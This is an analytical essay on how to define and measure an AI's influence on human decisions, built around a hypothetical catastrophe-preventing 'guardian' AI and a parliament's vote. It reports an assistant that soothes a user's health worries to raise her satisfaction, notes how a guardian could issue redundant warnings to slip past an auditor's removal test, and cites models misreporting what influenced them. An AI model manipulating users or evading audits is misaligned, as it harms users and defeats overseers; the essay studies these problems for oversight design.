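# Counterfactual definitions of influence and the baseline problem for an ever-present AI

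## Why influence needs a point of comparison

Under a counterfactual definition, a person, message or machine influenced a decision if the decision would have gone differently without it. People reason this way in court, in medicine and in ordinary talk, and it mostly works. The definition is harder to apply to a guardian AI, a very capable AI charged with preventing catastrophes and little else. Everybody knows it exists and plans around it, so "without it" could describe several quite different worlds, and the decision would go differently in only some of them. The baseline problem is choosing which of these worlds to compare with the actual one.

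The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a guardian in a mailing-list post of March 2000, where he called it "a trusted Sysop Mind" ("sysop" is short for system operator). His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described it as a kind of operating system for the Solar System, which would step in when somebody tried to create and abuse another mind and would otherwise stay "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes, but still there". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a more modest guardian, the "AI Nanny", in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). It would be only mildly superhuman. It would have surveillance powers, protect people from their own technologies, and delay the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence.

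Proposals like these usually include a promise of restraint. A non-interference clause makes that promise a rule by forbidding the guardian to influence human decisions beyond its protective task.

The rule is needed because, as Yudkowsky points out in *User manipulation*, an AI whose goals depend on people has, by default, a reason to influence them. An AI that succeeds by carrying out instructions will expect to succeed more often when the instructions are easy, so it benefits from getting people to give it easier ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Its makers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits.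 It therefore soothes her worries, and Alice ends up content with the kind of unhealthy diet she had asked it to help her avoid.

A guardian would have the same sort of reason on a larger scale, because pandemics are easier to stop in a country that funds its hospitals and elects cautious ministers. If it were free to act on that reason, it could justify interfering in nearly any vote as protection. The clause is meant to remove that justification.

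Early wordings of the promise mostly describe what the guardian wants or does. In a September 2000 post, Yudkowsky wrote that the Sysop would be instructed to stay friendly while preserving individual rights, not to create the best of all possible worlds. In a December 2001 post, he argued that a superintelligence's lack of any wish to boss people around could be as solid a safeguard as a physical barrier to interference. Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), an earlier popular sketch of his proposal, listed a strong inhibition against actions whose results most people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. This condition is already counterfactual, since most people would not know in advance. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) limited the job to keeping the peace. Its superintelligence would stop invasions, large-scale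 bioterror and rival systems that could end its protection, but would leave one-off murders to the police.

A guardian can act rarely, though, and still greatly change history. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes possible futures by the physicist Max Tegmark. One has a "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence with the goal of interfering as little as necessary to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence, and technological progress is "forever stymied" as a result. The Gatekeeper may intervene very little, but its interference is enormous when compared with the history people would have had without it.

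European law already contains a similar but narrower rule. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers effects as well as aims, so a provider can break it without intending to manipulate anybody. The ban applies when a system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique that leads people, or is meant to lead them, to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A guardian that keeps quiet uses no such technique, so the ban would probably not apply to it. A non-interference clause is broader and has to specify what "otherwise" means without relying on a list of forbidden techniques.

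### Counterfactuals, baselines and policies

The word "otherwise" introduces a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. The baseline is the alternative situation that the statement describes. Measuring influence means comparing the actual situation with this baseline.

Sometimes the baseline is so obvious that people leave it unstated. If an AI system flashes an image during a video too briefly for the viewer to notice, the natural comparison is the same video without the image. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses a similar comparison to measure influence on language models. The experimenters give a model a question along with several texts, each supporting a known answer, and record the model's answer. Then they remove one text, keep everything else fixed and ask four more times. The text had influence if the model tends to give the answer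 it supports only when the text is present. A text that supports the answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence.

This works because the experimenters can remove one thing and run the decision again. Nobody can rerun a parliament's decision that way. It is also impossible to remove a guardian from a country and hold the rest fixed, because years of budgets and laws have developed around it.

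Carroll and colleagues write that saying an AI system influenced a human requires answering the question "relative to what?" They compare against a system that always does nothing, and treat this as equivalent to the system's absence. That seems harmless for a video recommender, since one that never recommends anything might as well not be there. But when a guardian does nothing today, people still count on it for tomorrow, so its inaction differs from its absence.

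Formal definitions also leave the choice of baseline open. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the harm of a decision as the expected benefit people would have had if the AI had made a default decision instead. The default is an input to the formula, so changing it can make the same decision come out more or less harmful.

An action is something an agent does on one occasion, while a policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation, including situations that never come up. "Say nothing about Tuesday's vote" is an action. "Stop every pandemic and never comment on votes" is a policy, and members of parliament may have built their plans on it long before Tuesday. Asking whether the guardian made a difference can therefore mean asking about its silence on Tuesday or about its twenty years of reliable protection and silence. The policy can have made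 a difference even if nothing the guardian could have done on Tuesday would have mattered.

### The parliament's vote

Suppose a guardian has been in service for twenty years and everybody knows that it stops pandemics. A parliament is about to vote on renewing the country's own disease-surveillance programme, a network of clinics and laboratories that report unusual infections. The guardian says and does nothing about the vote. The percentages below are invented to make the comparisons definite.

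As things are, the chance of renewal is 30%. Plenty of members think the programme duplicates a service they already get for nothing. No one has lobbied them on the guardian's behalf. They simply know what it does. (That a system can shift a choice without arguing for anything is not far-fetched: in the experiments of *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), the mere presence of an AI prediction changed what people chose.)

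If nobody had ever built the guardian, the chance would be 80%, because a country without such a protector would mostly want advance warning of the next pandemic.

If its operators had switched the guardian off the night before and told the members, the chance would be 95%. This is higher than in the world that never had a guardian, because the country came to rely on the guardian over its twenty years of service and let some of its other defences lapse.

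If the guardian had published a yearly report on disease risks, with no recommendation about the programme, the chance would be 45%. The reports would have reminded some members of the risks that the guardian leaves to others.

Finally, if the members had reflected with full information about what the guardian covers, the chance would be 60%. The guardian's task is to prevent catastrophes. A measles outbreak in one city is bad but not a catastrophe, and the country's own programme might be what catches it. After reflecting, more members would want to keep the programme than do now, but fewer than if there were no guardian.

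A simple measure of influence is the actual chance minus the baseline chance:

shift = chance of renewal as things are − chance of renewal in the baseline

A negative shift means that renewal is less likely than it would be in the baseline. The measure uses chances because the vote happens only once. Something that cut the programme's chance of renewal from 80% to 30% affected its prospects, even if the programme is narrowly renewed. The measure is crude, because if the guardian's existence led some members to drop the programme and as many others to take it up, the changes could cancel and the shift would be zero. It also doesn't show whether an influence was wrongful. But it is enough to show how much depends on the baseline.

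| Baseline | Chance of renewal in the baseline | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian exists and keeps silent, as it actually does | 30% | 0 |
| The guardian publishes a yearly risk report without a recommendation | 45% | −15 |
| Members reflect with full information about what the guardian covers | 60% | −30 |
| Nobody ever built the guardian | 80% | −50 |
| Operators switched the guardian off the night before | 95% | −65 |

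The guardian's actual conduct, silence, is the same in every row. Compared with a world in which nobody built the guardian, that silence produces a shift of 50 points against renewal. If silence is taken as the guardian's normal conduct, there is no shift, because the baseline and the actual situation are the same.

Suppose a non-interference clause uses this measure and forbids the guardian to shift any vote by more than ten points. The guardian complies if the baseline is silence, but breaches the clause under every other baseline in the table. If the limit were twenty points, it would also comply when the baseline is the yearly report, but not under the remaining baselines. Better forecasting would not settle whether the guardian complied, because two auditors could agree on every percentage in the table and still disagree about which baseline to use.

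Most influences raise this difficulty less sharply, if at all. If a lobbyist whom few members have heard of kept quiet, fell ill the night before or had never been born, the vote would be almost the same. When she does speak up, her influence is therefore roughly the same against any of those baselines, and nobody has to choose between them. But the parliament's vote would be very different in each case if the guardian kept quiet, disappeared overnight or had never existed.

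The choice of baseline also determines what would count as a remedy. Had the guardian published its yearly report, the chance of renewal would have been 45% instead of 30%. The ten-point clause would forbid the report if the baseline were silence, because publishing it would have raised the chance by 15 points. But compared with a world in which nobody built the guardian, the report would have reduced the shift from 50 points to 35, so an auditor enforcing the same clause would want the guardian to publish it.

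## Definitions of influence as making a difference

Several fields have defined influence more exactly, and all of them treated it as making a difference. Political scientists wanted to measure power, security researchers wanted to prove that one computer user could not affect another, machine-learning researchers wanted artificial agents to coordinate, and philosophers wanted to know what a cause is. Each of their definitions contains its own baseline, sometimes well hidden, so the definitions do not by themselves settle the auditors' disagreement about the guardian.

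### A difference between two probabilities

The political scientist Robert Dahl suggested in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that "he can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, so the command shows no power over them. A policeman does have power over drivers if he makes them turn off a road where traffic normally goes straight.

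To measure it, Dahl subtracted one probability from another:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A performs some act, and p₂ is the probability if A does not. Suppose the US Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president makes a televised appeal and a 0.1 chance otherwise, so M is 0.3. In Dahl's example of a student named Jones, Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 1%, so M is 0, but a threat to fail him raises it to 99%, so M is 0.98. The formula does not include A's intentions. M is negative when A's act makes the response less likely, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably lead his son to go swimming instead.

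The shift in the parliament's vote came from the same kind of subtraction. In Dahl's baseline, A does not perform the act and nothing else relevant changes. This is easy to imagine for Jones but harder for the guardian, because the act could be its silence that day or its whole twenty years of service.

Dahl had trouble finding the baseline even for senators. He and two colleagues ranked 34 of them by their influence on Senate votes from 1946 to 1954. They needed to know how the Senate voted when a given senator did nothing beforehand, but the records showed only votes for and against. So they took each senator's vote as a sign of what he had done before it, and compared the bills he voted for with the bills he voted against. Dahl saw that a "chameleon" who did nothing beforehand, correctly guessed what the majority would do and voted with it would rank first without having influenced anybody.

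### A difference from the average response

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained artificial agents to play simple games together and rewarded them for influencing one another. To measure the influence of one agent's action, they calculated how likely the other agent was to make each possible response. Then they did the same for other actions the first agent could have taken, and averaged the results, giving more weight to the actions it was more likely to take. The action had influence to the extent that the response to it differed from this average. For two agents, the formula is:

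influence of action a = Σ p(b | a) × log₂( p(b | a) / p̄(b) ), summed over the possible responses b

p̄(b) = Σ π(a′) × p(b | a′), summed over the first agent's possible actions a′

In these formulas, p(b | a) is the probability of response b after action a, π(a′) is the probability that the first agent chooses action a′, and p̄(b) is the average probability of response b. The first line is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two sets are the same, and it is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2.

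Suppose the guardian can do one of two things on the morning of the vote: keep silent or issue a warning about disease. A particular member votes to renew the programme with probability 0.2 after silence and 0.8 after a warning. If the guardian keeps silent nine times out of ten, her average probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The two influences are then:

silence: 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.26) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.74) ≈ 0.01 bits

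warning: 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.26) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.74) ≈ 0.92 bits

The result changes a great deal if the guardian has different habits.

| How often the guardian keeps silent | Member's average chance of voting to renew | Influence of silence | Influence of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 26% | 0.01 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 10% of the time | 74% | 0.92 bits | 0.01 bits |

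The member reacts to silence in the same way in every row. But silence is more informative from a guardian that usually issues warnings than from one that rarely speaks. By this measure, a guardian that never spoke would have no influence. Dahl's M, by contrast, is 0.6 for the warning in every row, because his baseline does not depend on how often the guardian speaks.

Inaction was influential in the experiments. In a game where agents gather apples and clean a river, one agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. By standing still, it signalled to an agent cleaning the river that no apples had appeared.

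Jaques and colleagues describe the average as the other agent's behaviour "if it did not consider agent k", where k is the first agent. This overstates what the average shows when agent k is a guardian. Both the 0.2 and the 0.8 describe a member who has lived under the guardian's protection for twenty years, so no average of the two shows how she would vote if she had never heard of it.

### Deleting one user's commands

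Security researchers needed a stricter definition, since even a small leak can reveal a secret. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) considers a machine that takes commands from several users and shows each an output. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands would never change what the second group sees.

To write this out, let w be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it. Let view(u, w) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w, and let P_G(w) be the same sequence without the commands from group G. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if and only if:

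view(u, w) = view(u, P_G(w)) for every possible sequence w and every user u in G′

Suppose a warning from the guardian would appear on the member's screen. Deleting the warning from a sequence that contains one then changes what she sees. One such sequence is enough to establish interference, even if the guardian never actually issues a warning. So a permanently silent guardian that could put a warning on her screen has no influence by the measure of Jaques and colleagues, but does interfere by the definition of Goguen and Meseguer. The warning need not change her vote, since the definition concerns what she sees.

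The baseline here is the same history without the guardian's commands, so it matters when the history begins. If it begins on the morning of the vote, deleting the commands removes only the warning, and the member still remembers the twenty years before it. If it begins when the guardian entered service, deleting them also removes everything the guardian did to stop pandemics. Even then, people keep what they know from elsewhere. Goguen and Meseguer note that users can presumably get information outside the system, but leave this out of their model. People would often learn that there is a guardian in this way.

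If the definition applied to everything a guardian does, it would forbid the guardian to stop a pandemic, because people would notice the result. Goguen and Meseguer also allow for deleting only certain kinds of command. A clause could therefore require that the guardian's remarks about politics have no effect, without restricting its protective work.

Another option is to permit influence only by certain routes. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the example of an encryption controller that receives messages on its "Red" side and sends them to the network from its "Black" side. Each message's body must pass through an encryption unit, while the header takes a bypass because the network must be able to read it. Red inevitably affects Black, so the rule must limit that influence to the encryption unit and the bypass. Checking this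 requires tracing what happens after each Red action to see whether one of these two components acted before Black was affected.

### What exactly changed

When people say that a guardian influenced a vote, they may mean that it changed the result or only that it changed the chances. They may also mean an average effect, which can hide very different effects on individuals. Among 100 members like the one above, 20 might vote to renew after silence and 80 after a warning. On average, the warning adds 60 votes. Perhaps 60 members switched to supporting renewal and nobody else moved. Or the warning may have changed every vote, because all 80 original opponents switched to supporting renewal and the 20 original supporters resented the warning and switched to opposing it.

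We can't distinguish these cases from the totals alone, because nobody can observe how the same member votes both after a warning and after silence. Jaques and colleagues could get closer to individual effects because they had built their agents, whereas an auditor has no comparable access to a member of parliament. The researchers could hold an agent's internal state fixed and calculate how its action probabilities would differ after another action in the same situation, rather than estimate an average effect across situations.

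An influence can also change the reasons for a decision without changing the decision. Suppose a member is certain to vote against the programme with or without the guardian, so Dahl's M is zero. Without the guardian she would object to the cost, but with it she thinks the programme is redundant. If she later learns that the guardian will not deal with measles, her present reason no longer holds, whereas her objection to the cost would still have held.

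Finally, a total effect can include several routes, and there may be good reason for a clause to treat them differently. The chance of renewal is 50 points lower than if nobody had ever built the guardian. Suppose it would have been 70% if the country had had the same twenty quiet years but the members had put them down to luck. Then 10 of the 50 points come from the quiet years, because few members remember a serious outbreak. The other 40 come from what members expect the guardian to do in future. A clause can hardly forbid the 10-point effect, because it follows from the guardian doing its job. Whether a clause should forbid the 40-point effect is debatable. Separating the two routes requires another imaginary world, and so another baseline.

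### When a backup would have done the same

Suppose plague breaks out in a port. The guardian sees that the local doctors have decided on a quarantine that will work, so it does nothing, and the doctors end the outbreak. If they had decided otherwise, the guardian would have ended it instead. The doctors' choice therefore made no difference to whether the outbreak ended, and Dahl's M is zero, even though the doctors were the ones who ended it.

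Philosophers call this pre-emption. One potential cause produces the effect, while a backup that would have produced it goes unused. This is a serious problem for any definition that depends only on whether the effect would have happened without the cause. David Lewis had defended a counterfactual theory of causation for decades, and cases like this led him to revise it in *Causation as Influence* (2000).

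In one of Lewis's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Had she not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. Lewis's solution is to vary each throw slightly instead of only removing it. If Suzy throws a heavier rock or aims at the neck of the bottle, the bottle shatters differently. If Billy does the same, the shattering is almost unchanged. On Lewis's definition, one event influences another if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of the first would lead to a range of alterations of the second, at least some of which differ from one another. The definition counts changes in when and how the second event happens, as well as whether it happens.

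This works even when a backup is fully in operation. Suppose a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. They would still have advanced if either order had been missing. But the soldiers obey whoever has the higher rank, so they would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", while a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

The doctors also get some credit under Lewis's definition. If they had imposed the quarantine two days later, more people would have fallen ill. If the guardian would have needed an extra week to end the outbreak, the doctors' choice affected when it ended. The difficulty returns if the guardian is so capable that the outbreak would have ended at the same time and in the same way whatever the doctors did.

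Lewis considers a very similar case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist reads Jones's brain, predicts that he will do what she wants, and leaves him alone. Had she predicted anything else, she would have taken control of his brain. Jones would do the same thing whatever his initial brain state, so that state does not influence his behaviour. Lewis still counts it as a cause, because he holds that a chain of influences is enough for causation. Jones's initial state influences the situation just after the neuroscientist decides not to intervene, and that situation influences what he does. Likewise, the doctors' choice led the guardian to stand back with a quarantine in force, and the quarantine ended the outbreak. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, replies that not every pre-emption case contains such a chain.

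The words "not-too-distant" set the baseline in Lewis's definition. He discusses a fielder who catches a ball that was heading towards a high, thick wall with a window behind it. Lewis thinks people are in two minds about whether the catch saved the window. They will say it did if they take seriously the possibility that the ball would have cleared the wall or broken through it, and that it didn't if this seems too far-fetched.

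The doctors are like the fielder, and the guardian is like the wall. People who think the guardian could have missed the outbreak will say that the doctors saved lives, while people who think it could not have failed will say that the city was safe regardless. Lewis replaces the single alternative with a range, but people still have to decide which alternatives belong in it.

### When two causes are each enough

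In cases of overdetermination, each of two causes is enough to produce the outcome, and neither pre-empts the other. Suppose the guardian issues a warning and the health minister gives a speech on the same morning, and either alone would have made the parliament renew the programme. Removing only the warning or only the speech doesn't change the result, so by this test neither had any influence, although the programme would have ended if both had been absent.

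Lewis sets such symmetrical cases aside because it is unclear what people want to say about them. In *Overdetermining Causes*, the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues that when two rocks hit a window at once and each alone would have shattered it, each throw is a cause.

A non-interference clause cannot ignore these cases, because they create a loophole. A guardian that wanted the programme renewed could issue two warnings, each sufficient alone, and an auditor who removed them one at a time would find that neither made a difference. The auditor can close this loophole by deleting all of the guardian's commands together, as Goguen and Meseguer do, but the minister's speech would still remain. If the clause forbids only changes to the result, the guardian may campaign as hard as it likes for any result that other people would have brought about anyway.

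### Removal tests on AI models

Current tests of language models have the same blind spot. The removal test in *Did the Model Use That?* checks whether a model that gave the answer a text supports still gives it in four runs without the text. The text counts as influential if the answer comes back at most once, and as non-influential if it comes back three or four times. The test does not score cases where the answer comes back twice.

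Suppose two texts support the same answer and either would be enough to produce it. If the experimenters remove either one, the model still gives the answer because of the other, so both count as non-influential. The paper's tests with several texts avoided this problem because those texts supported conflicting answers. The paper does acknowledge a related limit: a text can reinforce an answer without changing it, so "non-influential" means only that the experimenters measured no change.

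Asking the model what influenced it is a poor substitute. The experimenters tested eleven leading models on questions that included a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models acknowledged this in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two acknowledged it more often, but also frequently credited suggestions that had made no difference.

Influence can depend on the counterfactual even without overdetermination. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues studied methods for identifying which training examples shaped a model's behaviour. These methods often rank the same examples differently, and researchers commonly blame approximation error. Li and colleagues suspected that the methods were measuring different things. They specify influence by three choices: which behaviour to measure, what to do to the training example,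 and how to obtain the new model after that change.

To test this, they trained a simple image classifier on pictures of clothing. The training problem had only one best solution, so they could compute the effects of a change accurately instead of roughly estimating them. They then varied one choice at a time. Removing an example gave a different ranking from giving it extra weight. The ranking from a single training step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from the formula for fully re-optimizing the model after a tiny change. Some choices mattered much less. For example, a five-step update gave nearly the same ranking as a one-step update.

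Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should agree on the same three choices before treating a disagreement between rankings as an error. Their classifier was small enough to recompute under each choice, so they could see how much each one mattered.

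## How an AI changes decisions by existing, staying silent and being available

In the parliament's vote, the chance of renewal was 50 percentage points lower than if nobody had built the guardian, although the guardian said and did nothing about the programme. This is a presence effect, a change in a decision that comes from what people know or believe about an AI rather than from anything it does on that occasion. People may give up a plan because they expect the guardian to stop it, or take its silence to mean that all is well. They may neglect their own precautions because they expect a rescue. Some behave differently just because an AI is observing them or predicting what they will do.

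### Expecting a reaction

People often adjust in advance to how somebody else will respond. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the "rule of anticipated reactions" in a 1937 book. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) uses the rule to explain why a record of successes can mislead. Suppose a US president sends Congress only the bills that most members will accept. Congress passes every one, so the president seems to control Congress, but Congress has shaped the bills without rejecting any.

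A guardian could prevent a great deal in the same way. Suppose the director of a laboratory wants to study a dangerous virus. The study is worth 10 to her if she can finish it, but she loses 5 if the guardian stops it halfway. A safer project is worth 4. If she thinks the guardian will stop the study with probability p, its expected value is:

10 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 10 − 15p

This is less than 4 when p is above 0.4, so a director who thinks the guardian will probably stop her never starts, and the guardian has nothing to stop. As people get better at predicting the guardian, it has to intervene less often, so an auditor who counts interventions may find the fewest when its influence is greatest.

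The director's decision depends only on her own belief. If she puts the probability at 0.5, she gives up the study even if the guardian would have let her finish it. Bachrach and Baratz suggest the name "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases like this, in which someone grudgingly does what he thinks another person wants and later finds out that he was wrong, or that the other never meant to punish him. A guardian can therefore influence decisions unintentionally. To correct the director's mistake, the guardian would have to make a statement, which a strict non-interference clause might forbid.

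There is good experimental evidence that beliefs about an AI can change people's decisions by themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, mostly about applying for jobs or college places. In one study, 2,321 people ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them, knowing that the best performers would join a pool of paid research participants. People who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked the analytical attributes higher than people who expected a human assessor. A third group also expected the algorithm, but first wrote down reasons why their assumptions about it could be wrong. This group ranked the analytical attributes about as high as the people who expected a human did. The differences were small, but the assessor was the same algorithm for both groups that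 expected one, so the difference between those two groups must have come from what people thought it would favor.

People also treat an AI differently when it makes decisions on another person's behalf. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) includes a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best if both cooperate. When a human decided for the other player, 77% of participants cooperated, compared with 70% when an AI did. Participants who didn't know whether they faced a human or an AI behaved much as they did with humans, which may tempt designers to hide a guardian AI's involvement. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports choices that lowered payoffs in all five of its games when the partner was an AI.

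Anticipated reactions are too common for a clause to forbid them all. Bachrach and Baratz note that even a farmer who sells 0.001% of the wheat supply is "taken into account" by the market in some sense, but think it would be absurd to call him powerful for that reason. The guardian differs from the farmer in how many plans would change if it were absent, and by how much.

### Silence as evidence

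Suppose a new infection has appeared and there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. The guardian warns people in 95% of cases where an infection is dangerous and, by mistake, in 1% of cases where it is harmless. Among 1,000 such infections, 100 would be dangerous, and the guardian would warn about 95 of these and keep silent about 5. Of the 900 harmless ones, it would warn about 9 and keep silent about 891. The chance of danger is then:

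after a warning: 95 / (95 + 9) ≈ 91%

after silence: 5 / (5 + 891) ≈ 0.6%

A health minister might have spent money on a 10% risk. After a week of silence from the guardian, she could reasonably spend it on something else, even though nobody has advised her to.

No choice of warning rates can avoid this while keeping the warnings useful. Let D stand for danger, W for a warning and S for silence. The original chance of danger is an average of the chances after a warning and after silence, weighted by how often each occurs:

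P(D) = P(W) × P(D | W) + P(S) × P(D | S)

Since P(W) + P(S) = 1, the left side also equals P(W) × P(D) + P(S) × P(D). Substituting this and rearranging gives:

P(S) × [P(D) − P(D | S)] = P(W) × [P(D | W) − P(D)]

If the guardian sometimes warns and its warnings make danger more likely, the right side is positive. The left side must then also be positive, so silence makes danger less likely. In the example, warnings are rare but raise the chance of danger by 81 percentage points, while silence is common and lowers it by 9.4 points. Multiplying each change by how often it occurs gives about 8.5 points in both cases.

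How much silence reveals depends on how reliably the guardian warns.

| Guardian warns if there is danger | Guardian warns if there is none | Chance of danger after silence | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 50% | 1% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 5% | 1% | 9.6% | 36% |
| Never | Never | 10% | No warnings occur |

A clause that banned warnings would put the guardian in the last row, but people could still learn from its inaction. If the guardian would close a port when a dangerous infection arrived, an open port is evidence that none has. The same equation applies with "intervention" in place of "warning". The guardian could remove that evidence too only by acting without anybody noticing or by no longer protecting people.

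The equation assumes that people know the guardian's habits, but members of the parliament might easily be wrong about them. Suppose the guardian never warns about measles. Its silence then leaves a 10% risk of an outbreak at 10%. But a member who thinks it warns about every serious infection will put the risk at 0.6%, about eighteen times too low.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied a similar ambiguity in fact-checking. If a website puts warnings on some false headlines, a headline without one may be unchecked, or someone may have checked it and found it true. In their first study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. Some participants saw no warnings, while others saw half of the false headlines marked as disputed by fact-checkers. The warnings lowered the average rating of the marked headlines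 from 0.220 to 0.187, but raised that of the unmarked false headlines to 0.229 and that of the true ones from 0.530 to 0.542.

These changes are tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the warnings. In the second study, the researchers used a large red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people who sometimes share political content whether they would consider sharing each headline. In one condition, the researchers also stamped some true headlines "TRUE".

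| Stamps in use | False headlines stamped "FALSE" | False headlines without a stamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29.8% would share |
| "FALSE" only | 16.1% would share | 36.2% would share |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 13.7% would share | 26.9% would share |

When only "FALSE" stamps were in use, 38.3% of participants believed that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. When both stamps were in use, 16.0% believed this, and the increase in sharing disappeared.

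It was sensible on average for the participants to trust unstamped headlines more. Half of all the headlines were true, but once 12 of the 16 false ones had a stamp, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true. The extra trust was misplaced for the four false headlines that had no stamp. Pennycook and colleagues use a formal model to show that a person who updates beliefs correctly will always trust unstamped headlines more. As a remedy, they tested making the absence of a stamp less ambiguous. A guardian could do the equivalent by saying which outbreaks it has assessed and which it leaves to others.

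Later results are mixed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labels on AI-generated images made people more susceptible to misinformation that used ordinary images, and suggests an implied truth effect as one explanation. It also notes that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they labelled headlines. People may sometimes overlook a missing label or draw no conclusion from it.

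Silence on one occasion can also change how people respond when the AI next speaks. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal-finance decisions with help from an AI. The AI advised some participants every time. Others were told that it would advise when its input was beneficial, and on two of the decisions they saw only "No advice available". Those two were chosen at random, so the silence carried no information about the decision, however participants interpreted it.

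On the last two decisions, both groups received advice. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% of those with the selective AI switched to its recommendation, compared with 38.2% of those whose AI had always advised. Among everyone else, 68.1% switched with the selective AI and 73.4% with the one that had always advised, a difference that could easily be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think the confident group found the quieter AI less tiring. They did not measure what anybody inferred from its silence. Still, the results suggest that a guardian that rarely comments on politics could have more influence on some people when it does.

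### Counting on rescue

People take less care when somebody else will bear part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. An insured driver may park in a rougher street. In 1975 the economist James Buchanan described the helper's side of the problem as the Samaritan's dilemma. People who can always count on help have less reason to avoid needing it, and the helper can't credibly threaten to refuse.

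A small game shows how this could affect the parliament. The country first decides whether to keep its disease-surveillance programme, which costs 3. There is then a 20% chance of a serious outbreak. With the programme, the country contains the outbreak itself and loses 5. Without it, the country loses 50 if nobody helps and 10 if the guardian helps. But if the guardian helps, the rest of the world loses 15, for example because the guardian closes borders.

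The guardian decides last, so we can work out its decision first. Suppose the country has dropped its programme and an outbreak has begun. The total loss is 10 + 15 = 25 if the guardian helps and 50 if it doesn't, so it helps. The country can foresee this when it decides whether to drop the programme.

| What happens | Expected cost to the country | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The country keeps the programme | 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4 | 4 |
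| The country drops it and the guardian would help | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 |
| The country drops it and nobody would help | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 10 |

Without the guardian, the country would keep the programme, since 4 is less than 10. With the guardian, it drops the programme and pays 2, although the total cost to everyone rises from 4 to 5. If the guardian announced that it would not rescue countries that neglect their own defences, the country would have no reason to believe it. When the outbreak comes, helping will still do less harm than standing by, and the guardian's job is to prevent catastrophes.

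The country may drop the programme even if it isn't sure of a rescue. If it thinks the guardian will help with probability q, dropping the programme has an expected cost of 2q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 8q, which is less than 4 when q is above 0.75.

Bachrach and Baratz cite a real case of a protector with little leverage. In the early 1960s, French president Charles de Gaulle pursued a European policy that excluded the United States while relying on American nuclear weapons to protect Europe. The US could have objected by withdrawing its protection, but this would have been a disaster for both the US and Europe, so the Kennedy administration never seriously considered it. A guardian with a duty to prevent catastrophes would have even less leverage, since it could not withdraw at all.

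But reduced precaution is not always bad. Suppose the rescue cost the rest of the world only 5. Dropping the programme would then have an expected cost to everyone of 0.2 × 15 = 3, less than the 4 it would cost to keep it. The country would be right to rely on the guardian, much as households rely on a fire brigade instead of each buying a fire engine. The presence effect is the same in both versions of the game, because the country keeps the programme without a guardian and drops it with one. So finding that people took fewer precautions does not by itself show that the guardian made anybody worse off.

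There is little direct evidence on people who have an AI available but don't use it. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), students on introductory programming courses described how AI affected their motivation. Some effects, such as a weaker sense of accomplishment, came from using it, but others came from knowing that it was there. Students wondered whether programming skills would stay valuable, and felt that their effort counted for less when classmates could get similar results with less work. These are the students' own accounts of their motives and may not match what they did.

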